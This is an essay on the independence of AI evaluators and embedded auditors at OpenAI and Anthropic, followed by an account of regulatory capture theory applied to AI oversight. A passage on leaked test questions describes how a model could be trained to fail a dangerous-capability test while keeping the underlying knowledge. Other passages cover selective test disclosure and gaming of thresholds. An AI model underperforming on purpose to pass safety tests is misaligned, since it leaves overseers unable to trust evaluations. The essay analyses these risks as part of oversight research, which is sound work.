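Interviews are most valuable where the paperwork is wrong or missing, such as when engineers explain that safety approval usually came after the launch date was public. Apollo would struggle to establish this kind of information independently, so it would often need OpenAI to confirm it. Asking for confirmation also tells OpenAI that somebody has talked, and if only a few people on the approved list could have known, the company may be able to guess who. Apollo's terms therefore make the company a check on what its employees say, whereas in 2025 METR used Anthropic's employees to check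 the company's written answers.

That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that carried out the investigation. The ostensible reason, in thezvi's paraphrase, was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration.

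The researchers base their case on Altman's promise to evaluators. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already publicly committed to employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors could see what employees see, and not if the company hired them for one particular task. He called Altman's post an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

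The two accounts are compatible, since the researchers could be right about the promise and still have broken a confidentiality rule. A company that lets outsiders in does need such rules. The public doesn't know what the researchers shared or with whom, so it can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. Either way, an OpenAI employee who considers telling an assessor something awkward will now remember that three colleagues lost their jobs over sharing information with outsiders. The approved list might help, since people on it know they are allowed to talk, though they may still wonder how much they can say.

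### METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research

A report that METR published on 5 November is the best public example of what deep access can produce. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. If the speedup became large, dangerous abilities might appear faster than anyone could prepare for them.

METR worked on this for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing power, test scores of unreleased models, and the company's own forecasts and analyses of the speed-up, and let it interview researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from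 1.3 to 3 times.

The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. For example, if the pace went from one unit of progress a year to two, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI.

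Outsiders could have made a rougher estimate. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for a released model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released, including three that finished training between July and October. The old estimate is well within METR's interval, so the new data are consistent with it. They also made the estimate more current and showed that the faster pace continued in models the public couldn't test.

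Access also helped METR discount a much more dramatic number. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one and with other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. Only an evaluator with inside access can find this kind of discrepancy. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and Anthropic's Responsible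 Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on managing risk. She concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

These findings were awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. They are a less clear test of METR's willingness to upset Anthropic's investors, because the company was about to sell shares to the public and some buyers might be pleased to learn that its models were improving twice as fast.

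### What the redactions cost

Under the agreement for this project, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful in reaching them. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, according to its statement on the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reposts in German. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and couldn't discuss. It found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

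The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can at least partly check the estimate of 1.9 because they can see test scores. They are much less able to check METR's statement that it saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles. This may be the most important conclusion in the report, but METR has little confidence in it and says its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the project. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the evidence together. Other experts might have been able to help, but they can't see that evidence. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

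Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, many of which matched his own. He accepted that redacting so much makes METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR worries about. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, covering its pace of development and where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

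The argument about a roadmap is serious. If a way of using AI agents doubled the pace of research at one company, a description of it would be very valuable to every other company. But Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to make the same cuts, so outsiders can't tell how much it would have published if only safety had been at stake. When METR reviewed the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report in March, it could comment on the stated reason for each of five cuts, but this is harder to do when most of the key evidence is missing.

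McCandlish also wrote that this work began well before the embedding and is separate from it, so the November report is not a good test of the October terms. The earlier agreement allowed Anthropic to redact anything non-public, while the embedded team faces only narrowly defined redactions. A fairer test will come when that team wants to publish something Anthropic considers a trade secret, and the outcome will depend on how narrow the definition is.

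### Are embedded evaluators independent?

Some critics object to who works at METR and who funds it. Its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Some of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

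METR can point to its record in reply. In May it publicly judged Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and in November it wrote that the company's public report understated the acceleration. By thezvi's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so the result it published went against its expectations. Former employees also know where a company keeps its records and which questions make engineers uncomfortable, and an embedded team would be difficult to staff without them.

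Evaluators who are willing to criticise a company can still share its blind spots. If they trained with its staff and have the same friends, both groups may agree on which dangers deserve six people's time and not notice the ones they left out. More evaluators from other backgrounds would help. SecureBio and Faculty might bring some variety to Anthropic, but they have less access and weaker publication rights than METR.

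The objection about revocable access seems stronger to me than the one about friendships, because the evaluators have more or less conceded it.

 

METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. The work took six days over three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and stood by their findings. But according to The Indian Express, they also disclosed that they had worried a harsh report might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after the next serious incident, and that this worry had shaped their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting.

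The motive is decent, and the worry may well be justified. But an honest evaluator who is thinking about the next incident may soften its account of this one. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anybody tells them so. METR has a lot to lose, because it published five assessments between 22 September and 5 November that depended on access from Anthropic or OpenAI, according to its publications list and the report on Anthropic's pace.

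Critics of OpenAI's programme differ mainly on whether the access will grow. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, finds the METR project extremely narrow but considers the four collaborations a reasonable first step. thezvi is glad OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, and hopes the pilots will lead to the access Altman promised. The dismissed researchers think OpenAI is already retreating. Some evidence should come in early 2027, when Transluce's follow-up is due and it should be clear whether METR's second study has an agreed scope.

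In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI, one of which would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement. That could stop a company from removing its evaluators after an unfavorable report. Legislators would still have to decide which trade secrets the evaluators may see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the promise of employee-like access has already fallen short over trade secrets, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

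## How does regulatory capture work?

METR and Redwood Research admitted that worry about future access affected how they wrote up the Hugging Face attack. Economists and lawyers have studied such pressures for more than fifty years, mostly in older industries such as trucking, oil and banking. They disagree about how an industry captures its overseers, and therefore about how to prevent it.

### Concentrated benefits and dispersed costs

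In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually obtains regulation for itself, and that the rules then work mainly in its favour. He was rejecting the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now closely associate the article with the idea.

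Stigler treated regulation as something an industry buys. Governments can coerce people, which even the largest company can't lawfully do, and an industry can benefit from this power in four ways: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and fixed prices. Barriers are often worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion a year. Half that amount in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry, but refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. The federal airline regulator also kept out competitors, and had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

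Stigler explained why a democracy puts up with this by drawing on Mancur Olson's theory that small groups organise more easily because each member has more at stake. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people $1 a year and brings ten companies $8 million each. The country loses $20 million overall, but hardly anyone would spend an evening studying the rule to save a dollar, while each company can afford lawyers, lobbyists and campaign donations. Voters also can't vote on the rule itself. They elect a representative who decides on hundreds of issues, and a representative who turns down ten large industries gives all ten a reason to support an opponent.

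Some of his best evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel ones. Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks to carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but half that if they served two or more and therefore competed with the trains.

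Stigler's tests on occupational licensing gave his theory less support. He expected large and urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". A critique on ProMarket, a website about competition and regulation, lists overclaiming as the first of five weaknesses in Stigler's article.

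Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) is less one-sided. In his model, a politician who raises a regulated price gains support from the industry and loses support from its customers. The politician keeps raising the price until another dollar would lose as much support as it gained. That price is usually between the competitive price and the price a monopolist would charge, so the industry gets part of what it wants. According to Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988), economists adopted this broader view after some consumer groups became powerful and regulators in the 1970s didn't always side with business.

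According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman has also argued that a useful rule can still protect established companies. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large manufacturers can afford it more easily than small ones. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a similar argument against new AI laws. But a rule that hurts small companies may still benefit the public overall if it saves enough lives.

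Most of the industries Stigler studied wanted regulation, but a company under safety oversight may want less of it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls it "corrosive capture" when an industry weakens the rules instead of using them to keep rivals out. The incentives are much the same as in Stigler's cases, since a company that skips a safety test keeps all the savings while everyone shares the risk. But these incentives don't explain how a company could influence an inspector who already has evidence against it.

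### A supervisor who can keep a secret

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), Tirole studied how members of an organisation can collude against the person in charge. He and Laffont then applied the idea to regulation in a 1991 paper. Their model has three parties: a principal (Congress), a supervisor (a regulatory agency) and a firm. Congress makes the rules and pays the bills, but doesn't know how efficient the firm is. The firm knows, and the agency sometimes finds out, and Congress relies on the agency's report.

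Suppose Congress wants to buy a service that costs an inefficient firm 300 to provide and an efficient firm 200. If Congress can't do without the service and doesn't know which kind of firm it is dealing with, it may have to offer 300, which gives an efficient firm a gain of 100. If the regulatory agency proves before the contract is signed that the firm is efficient, Congress pays only 200 and the firm loses that gain. An efficient firm would therefore spend up to 100 to keep the agency quiet.

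Favours usually cost the giver more than they are worth to the receiver. Laffont and Tirole assume that each unit of benefit to the supervisor costs the firm 1 + λ. The extra λ reflects the risk of prosecution, the fact that an official would rather have cash than an expensive dinner, and the discomfort of an official who believes in public service. Since the firm won't spend more than R, the supervisor can receive at most R/(1 + λ) for staying silent. The supervisor therefore reports the truth if the reward for reporting, w, is large enough:

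w ≥ R/(1 + λ)

With R = 100 and λ = 1, the reward must be at least 50. A reward of 40 would be too small, because the firm could give the supervisor 45 at a cost of 90 and still come out 10 ahead. At 50, matching the reward would cost the firm 100, which is all it stood to gain. If favours were harder to arrange and λ were 4, a reward of 20 would be enough. If favours cost the firm only what the supervisor received (λ = 0), the reward would have to be the full 100.

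Laffont and Tirole also consider channels other than bribes. Officials may hope for a job in the industry, have friends there, or appreciate a company that doesn't criticise their agency in public. The industry can also donate to politicians who influence the agency. Some of these favours probably have a low λ. For example, a job offer may cost the firm very little if it needed to hire someone anyway.

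One remedy is to raise the reward for reporting. Congress pays it only when the agency proves that a firm is efficient, so the average cost is lower than the reward itself. If half of all firms are efficient and the agency finds proof in 40% of those cases, Congress pays the reward of 50 in a fifth of all cases, or 10 per firm on average.

The other remedy is to reduce what the firm gains from the agency's silence. Instead of paying a fixed 300, Congress could cover the firm's actual costs and let it keep 40% of any saving below 300. An efficient firm would then receive 240 and keep 40 as profit, so a reward of 20 would be enough to make the agency report. But a firm that keeps only 40% of its savings has less reason to look for them. In the full model, Congress uses both remedies. When the agency has found nothing, an inefficient firm makes less effort to cut costs, produces less and charges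 more than it would if collusion were impossible.

Nobody in this model pays a bribe, because Congress sets the terms so that bribery isn't worthwhile. The public still bears the cost of preventing it, through the rewards and the weaker incentives. Laffont and Tirole call visible attempts at capture the "tip of the iceberg"; the part below the surface is the set of rules that exist to prevent collusion. The possibility of capture may therefore impose large costs even on an industry without bribery scandals. Efficient firms lose as well, since Congress leaves them less profit than it would if it could trust the agency.

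The agency in the model can help an interest group only by hiding evidence, so only groups that benefit from its silence have a reason to court it. Customers who want more output at lower prices don't benefit, because Congress orders more output when it is well informed. Environmentalists might benefit if pollution rises with output, because a poorly informed Congress orders less. Laffont and Tirole find that better-organised environmentalists can then increase the firm's profit, provided that Congress can't shut the firm down. So letting a second interest group influence the agency doesn't necessarily offset the influence of the first.

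### Which assumptions are strong

In the model, Congress is a benevolent judge of the public interest, which Laffont and Tirole themselves call an oversimplification. A Congress that depended on the firm's donations might not want to reward the agency for reports that were awkward for the firm. Stigler would have expected this, since he thought it pointless to preach to regulators who favour an industry while their political support comes from it. He wanted to reward them for something other than their services to the industry.

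Another strong assumption is that the supervisor can hide proof but can't invent it. If evidence were easy to fake, a reward of 50 for every damaging report would encourage false ones. The firm in the model also knows what the supervisor has found. In practice a firm may not know, which would make it hard to pay the supervisor to keep quiet. This assumption may make capture look easier than it is.

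The model also assumes that the agency's budget determines its chance of finding evidence. It therefore doesn't cover an agency that stays on good terms with a firm by not looking very hard, although Tirole warns in his earlier paper that collusion can reduce a supervisor's effort as well as what the supervisor passes on. Reduced effort is harder to fix with a reward for reporting, because the supervisor may have found nothing to report.

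The firm and the regulator must also trust each other, since no court would enforce their bargain. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) suggest in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that jobs can solve this problem better than bribes. A firm that hires lenient former regulators publicly shows current ones that it rewards leniency. Even so, they find that banning such jobs completely is usually less efficient than deciding whether to allow them based on what the regulator reported.

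The example above holds λ fixed. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 1998) instead lets the cost of a secret deal depend on how much is at stake, how accurate the supervisor's information is and how much the supervisor dislikes risk. Cutting R from 100 to 40 might then change λ too, so the reward needed might not fall in proportion.

In *A Theory of Soft Capture*, Agrell and Gautier doubt that secret deals explain much regulatory capture, because they consider the evidence for bribery and revolving doors "scarce and inconclusive". They propose that capture can work through the information a firm supplies. An agency that finds its own investigations expensive may pass on the firm's convenient but less accurate figures, even though nobody has offered it anything.

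### Too much information

A firm can also influence a regulator by giving it too much information. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, described this in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). People use "information capture" to mean either withholding information an overseer needs or burying it in other material, but Wagner was concerned with the second.

When an American federal agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite public comments and consider them. If it ignores an important objection, a court may strike the rule down. Anyone who might sue later therefore wants every possible objection on the record, with no limit on length. A well-funded industry can file long technical arguments on dozens of points, and the agency's staff have to read and answer them all. Groups with less money can't pay experts to check the material, so they contest a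 few points or give up. The agency then hears mainly from the industry, and conceding some points may be the quickest way to finish the rule.

If thirty companies each file 500 pages, an expert who reads 20 pages an hour would need 750 hours, or almost 19 weeks of full-time work, to read everything once. Comment periods often last only a month or two. A large trade association could assign ten experts to read the filings, but a small charity probably couldn't. The companies would gain an advantage even if every page were accurate and relevant.

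Rewarding officials for reporting, the first remedy in Laffont and Tirole's model, does little to help an honest official who can't find the important information in a company's submissions. Limiting the length of submissions might help, as might giving the industry's critics money to hire their own experts. But a strict limit could keep out evidence the agency needs, and companies would reasonably complain if they lost a case over a point they had no room to explain.

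*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, looking for signs of information capture. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and legal sources. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture.

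This is useful evidence against the idea that companies dominate by citing more research. It is a weaker test of Wagner's theory, because holding length constant removes much of the difference in volume that she worried about. Tran and colleagues also left out reports that commenters attached, and public comments don't include what companies tell officials in private meetings.

They also describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came without any change to the binding text. This fits Wagner's account of agencies that spend time replying to comments mainly to protect themselves in court. But it also means an agency can discuss an industry's objections at length and then reject them.

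### Identity, status and relationships

American financial regulators often shared the banks' views before the 2008 crisis. To explain this, the law professor James Kwak suggests in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that regulators can absorb an industry's views much as people absorb their friends' views, without expecting anything in return.

Kwak describes three ways this can happen. People are more easily persuaded by those they identify with, so a regulator who thinks of herself as a financial economist may find a bank's economists more convincing than a consumer advocate. People also defer to those they consider cleverer or more successful, and they find it harder to disappoint somebody they know and expect to meet again. These influences probably matter most when a question is complicated and the evidence doesn't settle it, because the regulator then has to decide whose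 judgement to trust.

In the three-party model, a supervisor knows that a finding is damaging and decides whether to hide it in exchange for payment. A culturally captured supervisor may sincerely consider the same finding unimportant. Higher rewards for reporting and bans on gifts would then achieve little. Regular contact with the industry's critics might do more, if the supervisor took them seriously.

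Cultural capture is difficult to establish from the outside. Many financial regulators believed in light regulation before they had met any bankers, and governments sometimes appointed them for that reason. A regulator may also agree with her friends in the industry because a good argument persuaded her. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compare regulators who started with similar views but had different amounts of contact with the industry.

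### What would prove capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Carpenter and the historian David Moss, argues that people diagnose capture far too easily, often because a regulator did something an industry liked. It says anyone who alleges capture should do three things: give an account of the public interest that others could challenge with evidence, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and did something that plausibly caused a good part of it.

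Suppose an agency stops requiring a safety test for gas boilers after manufacturers lobby against it. Someone who calls this regulatory capture would first have to argue that the test was worth having, for example because it prevented 30 deaths a year at a reasonable cost. Next, they would have to show that dropping it left the public worse off and the manufacturers better off. Finally, they would need evidence that the lobbying influenced the decision. If a new government had already promised to abolish the test, or the agency had just lost half of its inspectors, the agency might have dropped the test anyway.

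Influence alone doesn't meet this standard. The manufacturers may have influenced the agency by showing that the test missed most dangerous boilers, in which case the public gained. Agreement isn't enough either, because the agency could have reached the same conclusion from its own data. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter for the point that a match between a rule and one group's preferences doesn't establish capture. Shared expertise is even weaker evidence. If the agency's engineers trained at a boiler company, they may have picked up its prejudices, but they may also know which faults the company tends to hide.

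The manufacturers could sincerely believe that the test was useless and still meet the requirement of intent, if they set out to change the policy. But the requirement is hard to apply to cultural capture. A company that courts regulators with conferences and dinners to win them over may meet it, but regulators who simply admire successful people may be just as biased without the industry having done anything to capture them.

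Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. In strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation or with a different agency. In weak capture, the industry has made the regulation worse, but the regulation still does more good than harm. Critics often demand that an agency be abolished because they have evidence of industry influence, without checking which kind of capture it shows. In the boiler example, an agency that wrongly dropped one test might still prevent hundreds of deaths with its remaining tests.

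Scholars also disagree about how common capture is. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) includes a "skeptical note" on Stigler's theory by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and an essay in which Richard Epstein argues that interest-group politics is thriving but industry often comes second to other groups. If Epstein is right, one of those groups could easily be responsible for an unexplained policy that harms the public.

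A demanding standard of evidence will miss some real capture. People disagree about what the public interest requires, and the best evidence of a company's intentions is usually in its own files. If an industry keeps a rule from being proposed, there may be no visible change in policy. Carpenter and Moss accept that capture is real and sometimes serious, but they want evidence before anyone blames it for a particular decision.

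Governments need not wait for such proof before they guard against capture. Judges step aside from cases that involve their relatives, although nobody has shown that they would have ruled unfairly. A similar rule for regulators would need only good reason to think that a certain tie could distort their judgement, and benefits that outweigh the rule's drawbacks, which may be large when experts are scarce.

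## How can information passing between developers and overseers give developers influence?

Overseers of AI companies get much of their information from the companies, and reveal a good deal about their own work in return. A developer can gain influence by choosing what to disclose, which shapes what an overseer believes, and by learning how the overseer works, which helps it prepare for the next inspection. A company may do both without bribing anyone or intending to mislead.

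### Choosing which results to show

A company can mislead an overseer with only true results by choosing which ones to show. Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each test flags a dangerous model with probability 0.4 and, because of false alarms, a safe one with probability 0.1. The company runs three tests, and none flags the model. The chance of this is 0.6³, or 0.216, if the model is dangerous and 0.9³, or 0.729, if it is safe, so the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 0.216/(0.216 + 0.729), or about 23%.

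Now suppose the company ran ten tests and picked three clean results to show. A dangerous model passes at least three tests out of ten almost 99% of the time, and a safe one practically always does. The three clean results therefore barely change the probability of danger, which stays at about 50%. An overseer who assumed the company had run only three tests would put it at 23%.

The probability of danger depends heavily on the seven missing results. It is about 96% if the model tripped four of the ten tests and about 9% if it tripped only one. The overseer therefore needs to know about every test the company ran, including the ones it abandoned halfway.

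Honest companies also lose out when overseers can't find out how many tests a company ran. If the overseer thinks it equally likely that the company ran three tests or ten, three clean results lower the probability of danger only to about 41%, so a company that ran three tests and passed them all gets much less credit than it deserves. The overseer could treat every missing result as a failure, which would give companies a reason to publish everything. But this approach works only if the overseer knows which tests exist.

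Companies select what they disclose, as METR found when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, and in nine of the interviews the experts named information management as an important way for the industry to influence policy. One pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Another said that companies share examples of responsible behaviour partly to shape regulators' idea of good practice. It is much harder to show that the missing information would have changed a regulator's decision.

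### Burying the overseer in material

Wagner's theory that companies can overwhelm an agency with information has little direct support in AI so far. It came up in only one of the 17 interviews, when the expert noted that many companies had commented on a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The paper describes this as a possible, limited example.

Federal AI policy draws a large number of comments, mostly from individuals rather than companies. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments and set aside 10,452 for being under two pages long. About 80% of those short comments came from individuals. Counting comments understates how much of the text comes from companies, since one company's submission can be as long as fifty letters from the public. Overload may be a bigger danger inside a company than in public comment, because an evaluator with a few days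 to work could receive thousands of pages of logs, but there is no public evidence of a developer doing this on purpose.

### Supplying the concepts and the tests

Regulators of a new technology need words for its risks and ways to measure them, and AI companies had both before most governments did. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a framework of "if-then" commitments, under which the company adds certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability in a test. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

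A regulator who adopts such a framework also adopts the company's view of which abilities matter and what counts as a worrying score. Experts told Wei and colleagues that voluntary commitments effectively set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. California's SB 53 partly fits this description, since it requires large developers to publish the kind of risk framework that several had already written.

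The choice of test can also determine whether a model passes. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) points out that the tests did not cover what happens after someone removes the model's safeguards, which is cheap to do by fine-tuning. A model that anybody could make unsafe would have passed a standard based on Meta's method. Paskov and colleagues want independent researchers, housed within the bodies that the AI Act created, to maintain the EU's evaluation standards.

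Risks that don't fit the companies' categories may get less attention. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that corporate initiatives and technical research have shaped current priorities in AI safety, and that these priorities neglect addiction and the loss of human skills. That may be right, but governments have their own reasons to put weapons and cyberattacks first, and might have done so without the companies' frameworks.

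This seems to me the best-supported channel of influence from developers to overseers. Experts named agenda-setting, which includes supplying standards and measures, in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel. Still, borrowing a company's idea is harmless if the idea is good, and critics would have to show that regulators would otherwise have chosen something better for the public.

### Access as a favour

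METR has acknowledged that its need for access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. A developer can also influence what outsiders report without pressuring them, by choosing whom to invite. Suppose ten equally competent evaluators disagree about how worrying a certain kind of evidence is, and a developer gives access only to the three who worry least. Each writes an honest report, but the public gets a more reassuring picture than it would have from all ten.

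One of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues said that in academia, companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Academics also depend on companies for the computing power they need to study large models. Yew and Judge point out that the AI Safety Fund, which pays for research by "independent researchers", gets part of its money from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI.

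Evaluators' dependence on developers is well documented, but its effect on their findings is not. To measure that effect, an outsider would need to know which evaluators a company turned down and what they would have written, and companies don't usually publish that.

### Test questions that leak

Overseers also reveal information to developers. The most obvious danger is that test questions end up in a model's training data, so that the model can answer them without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Paskov and colleagues note that this becomes more likely as a test gets older. They suggest that developers provide evidence that the questions were not in the training data, and an assurance that they did not otherwise use the test to develop the model.

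FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, shows how this can undermine confidence in a result even if nobody cheated. The research organisation Epoch AI published it in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2%. Epoch updated its paper the same day to mention that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

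Few people noticed until January 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that a contractor for Epoch then complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been informed. According to The Decoder, most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, while OpenAI had access to many of the problems and their solutions.

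Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has the statements and solutions for all except a holdout set of 50. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the problems was only verbal. A commenter on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* urged Epoch to get the promise in writing.

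OpenAI staff said the company had not used the problems to guide the development of o3, and the public evidence doesn't show that it did. But Epoch couldn't vouch for the 25% score until it had tested the model on the holdout set, which wasn't finished. A developer could also keep the promise not to train on the problems and still use them to choose which of twenty versions of a model to release, which would tend to inflate the score.

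Besiroglu apologised and said Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, especially with the mathematicians. Epoch explained who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to be more transparent with contributors. It also continued work on the holdout set so that it could check results itself.

The holdout set would reveal serious cheating but could miss minor cheating. Suppose a model solved 25% of the 250 problems OpenAI could see and only 10% of the other 50. If the two sets were equally hard, chance would rarely produce such a large gap. A five-point gap would prove very little, because a model that can solve a quarter of such problems could easily score 12 points above or below that on a set of 50.

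A developer wants a high score on a mathematics test but may want a low one on a test of dangerous abilities. If the questions in a biology test leaked, a developer could train its model to answer them incorrectly while leaving the underlying knowledge largely intact. The model would then pass the safety test without being any safer. FrontierMath is good evidence that a developer can gain access to test content without the public knowing, but no comparable case involving a safety test has become public.

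### Advance notice and known thresholds

A company that knows when inspectors are coming can correct its practices just before they arrive. If its staff fail to keep proper safety logs one week in five, a surprise check of the current week's logs has a 20% chance of finding the problem, and five such checks in different weeks have a 67% chance of finding it at least once. With a month's notice, the company could make sure its staff kept proper logs during the week of the inspection.

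Inspectors often have to give AI developers advance notice, because the developer has to set up the model, the accounts and the computers. There is no well-documented case of an AI developer staging its practices for an inspection, but there have been few inspections of the kind that would reveal it.

Knowing a regulator's thresholds can be just as useful. Suppose a model may go on sale if it solves fewer than 20% of the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities, and its true rate is 22%. On a fresh set of 100 tasks, the model has roughly a 27% chance of scoring below the limit by luck. A company that could run the test on five fresh sets and submit the best result would have about an 80% chance of passing. An overseer who saw all five results would probably not be fooled.

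Companies can also design their models to stay below a threshold, or try to change the threshold itself. SB 53's main duties apply only above 10^26 computing operations, so a developer could stop just short of that. Yew and Judge cite Hooker (2024) on how federated learning, which trains a model across many separate machines, could help companies avoid such limits. An expert from an EU think tank told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the computing threshold in the AI Act so that it would cover fewer models.

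Even so, keeping legal thresholds secret would be a bad remedy, because companies need to know which laws apply to them. A regulator can publish the rule and the kinds of ability it will test while withholding the exact questions and the date of the next inspection.

### Early sight of findings

A developer that sees an evaluator's draft can correct mistakes, as happened with METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports. It can also find out which criticisms the evaluator is least sure of, prepare a public reply, or release its own account first. The extra time matters because journalists and legislators often pay most attention to a report on the day it is published. METR disclosed that it had changed the tone and emphasis of its Hugging Face report after OpenAI's comments, which is direct evidence that a developer's comments can affect how a report reads. Outsiders have only METR's word on whether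 the changes made the report less accurate.

But withholding findings from developers would be dangerous, because only they can repair a model that stays on their servers. The British and American institutes have found faults that companies then fixed before release, which made the public safer. An evaluator who hid a serious vulnerability to protect a test would defeat the purpose of testing, which is to make models safer.

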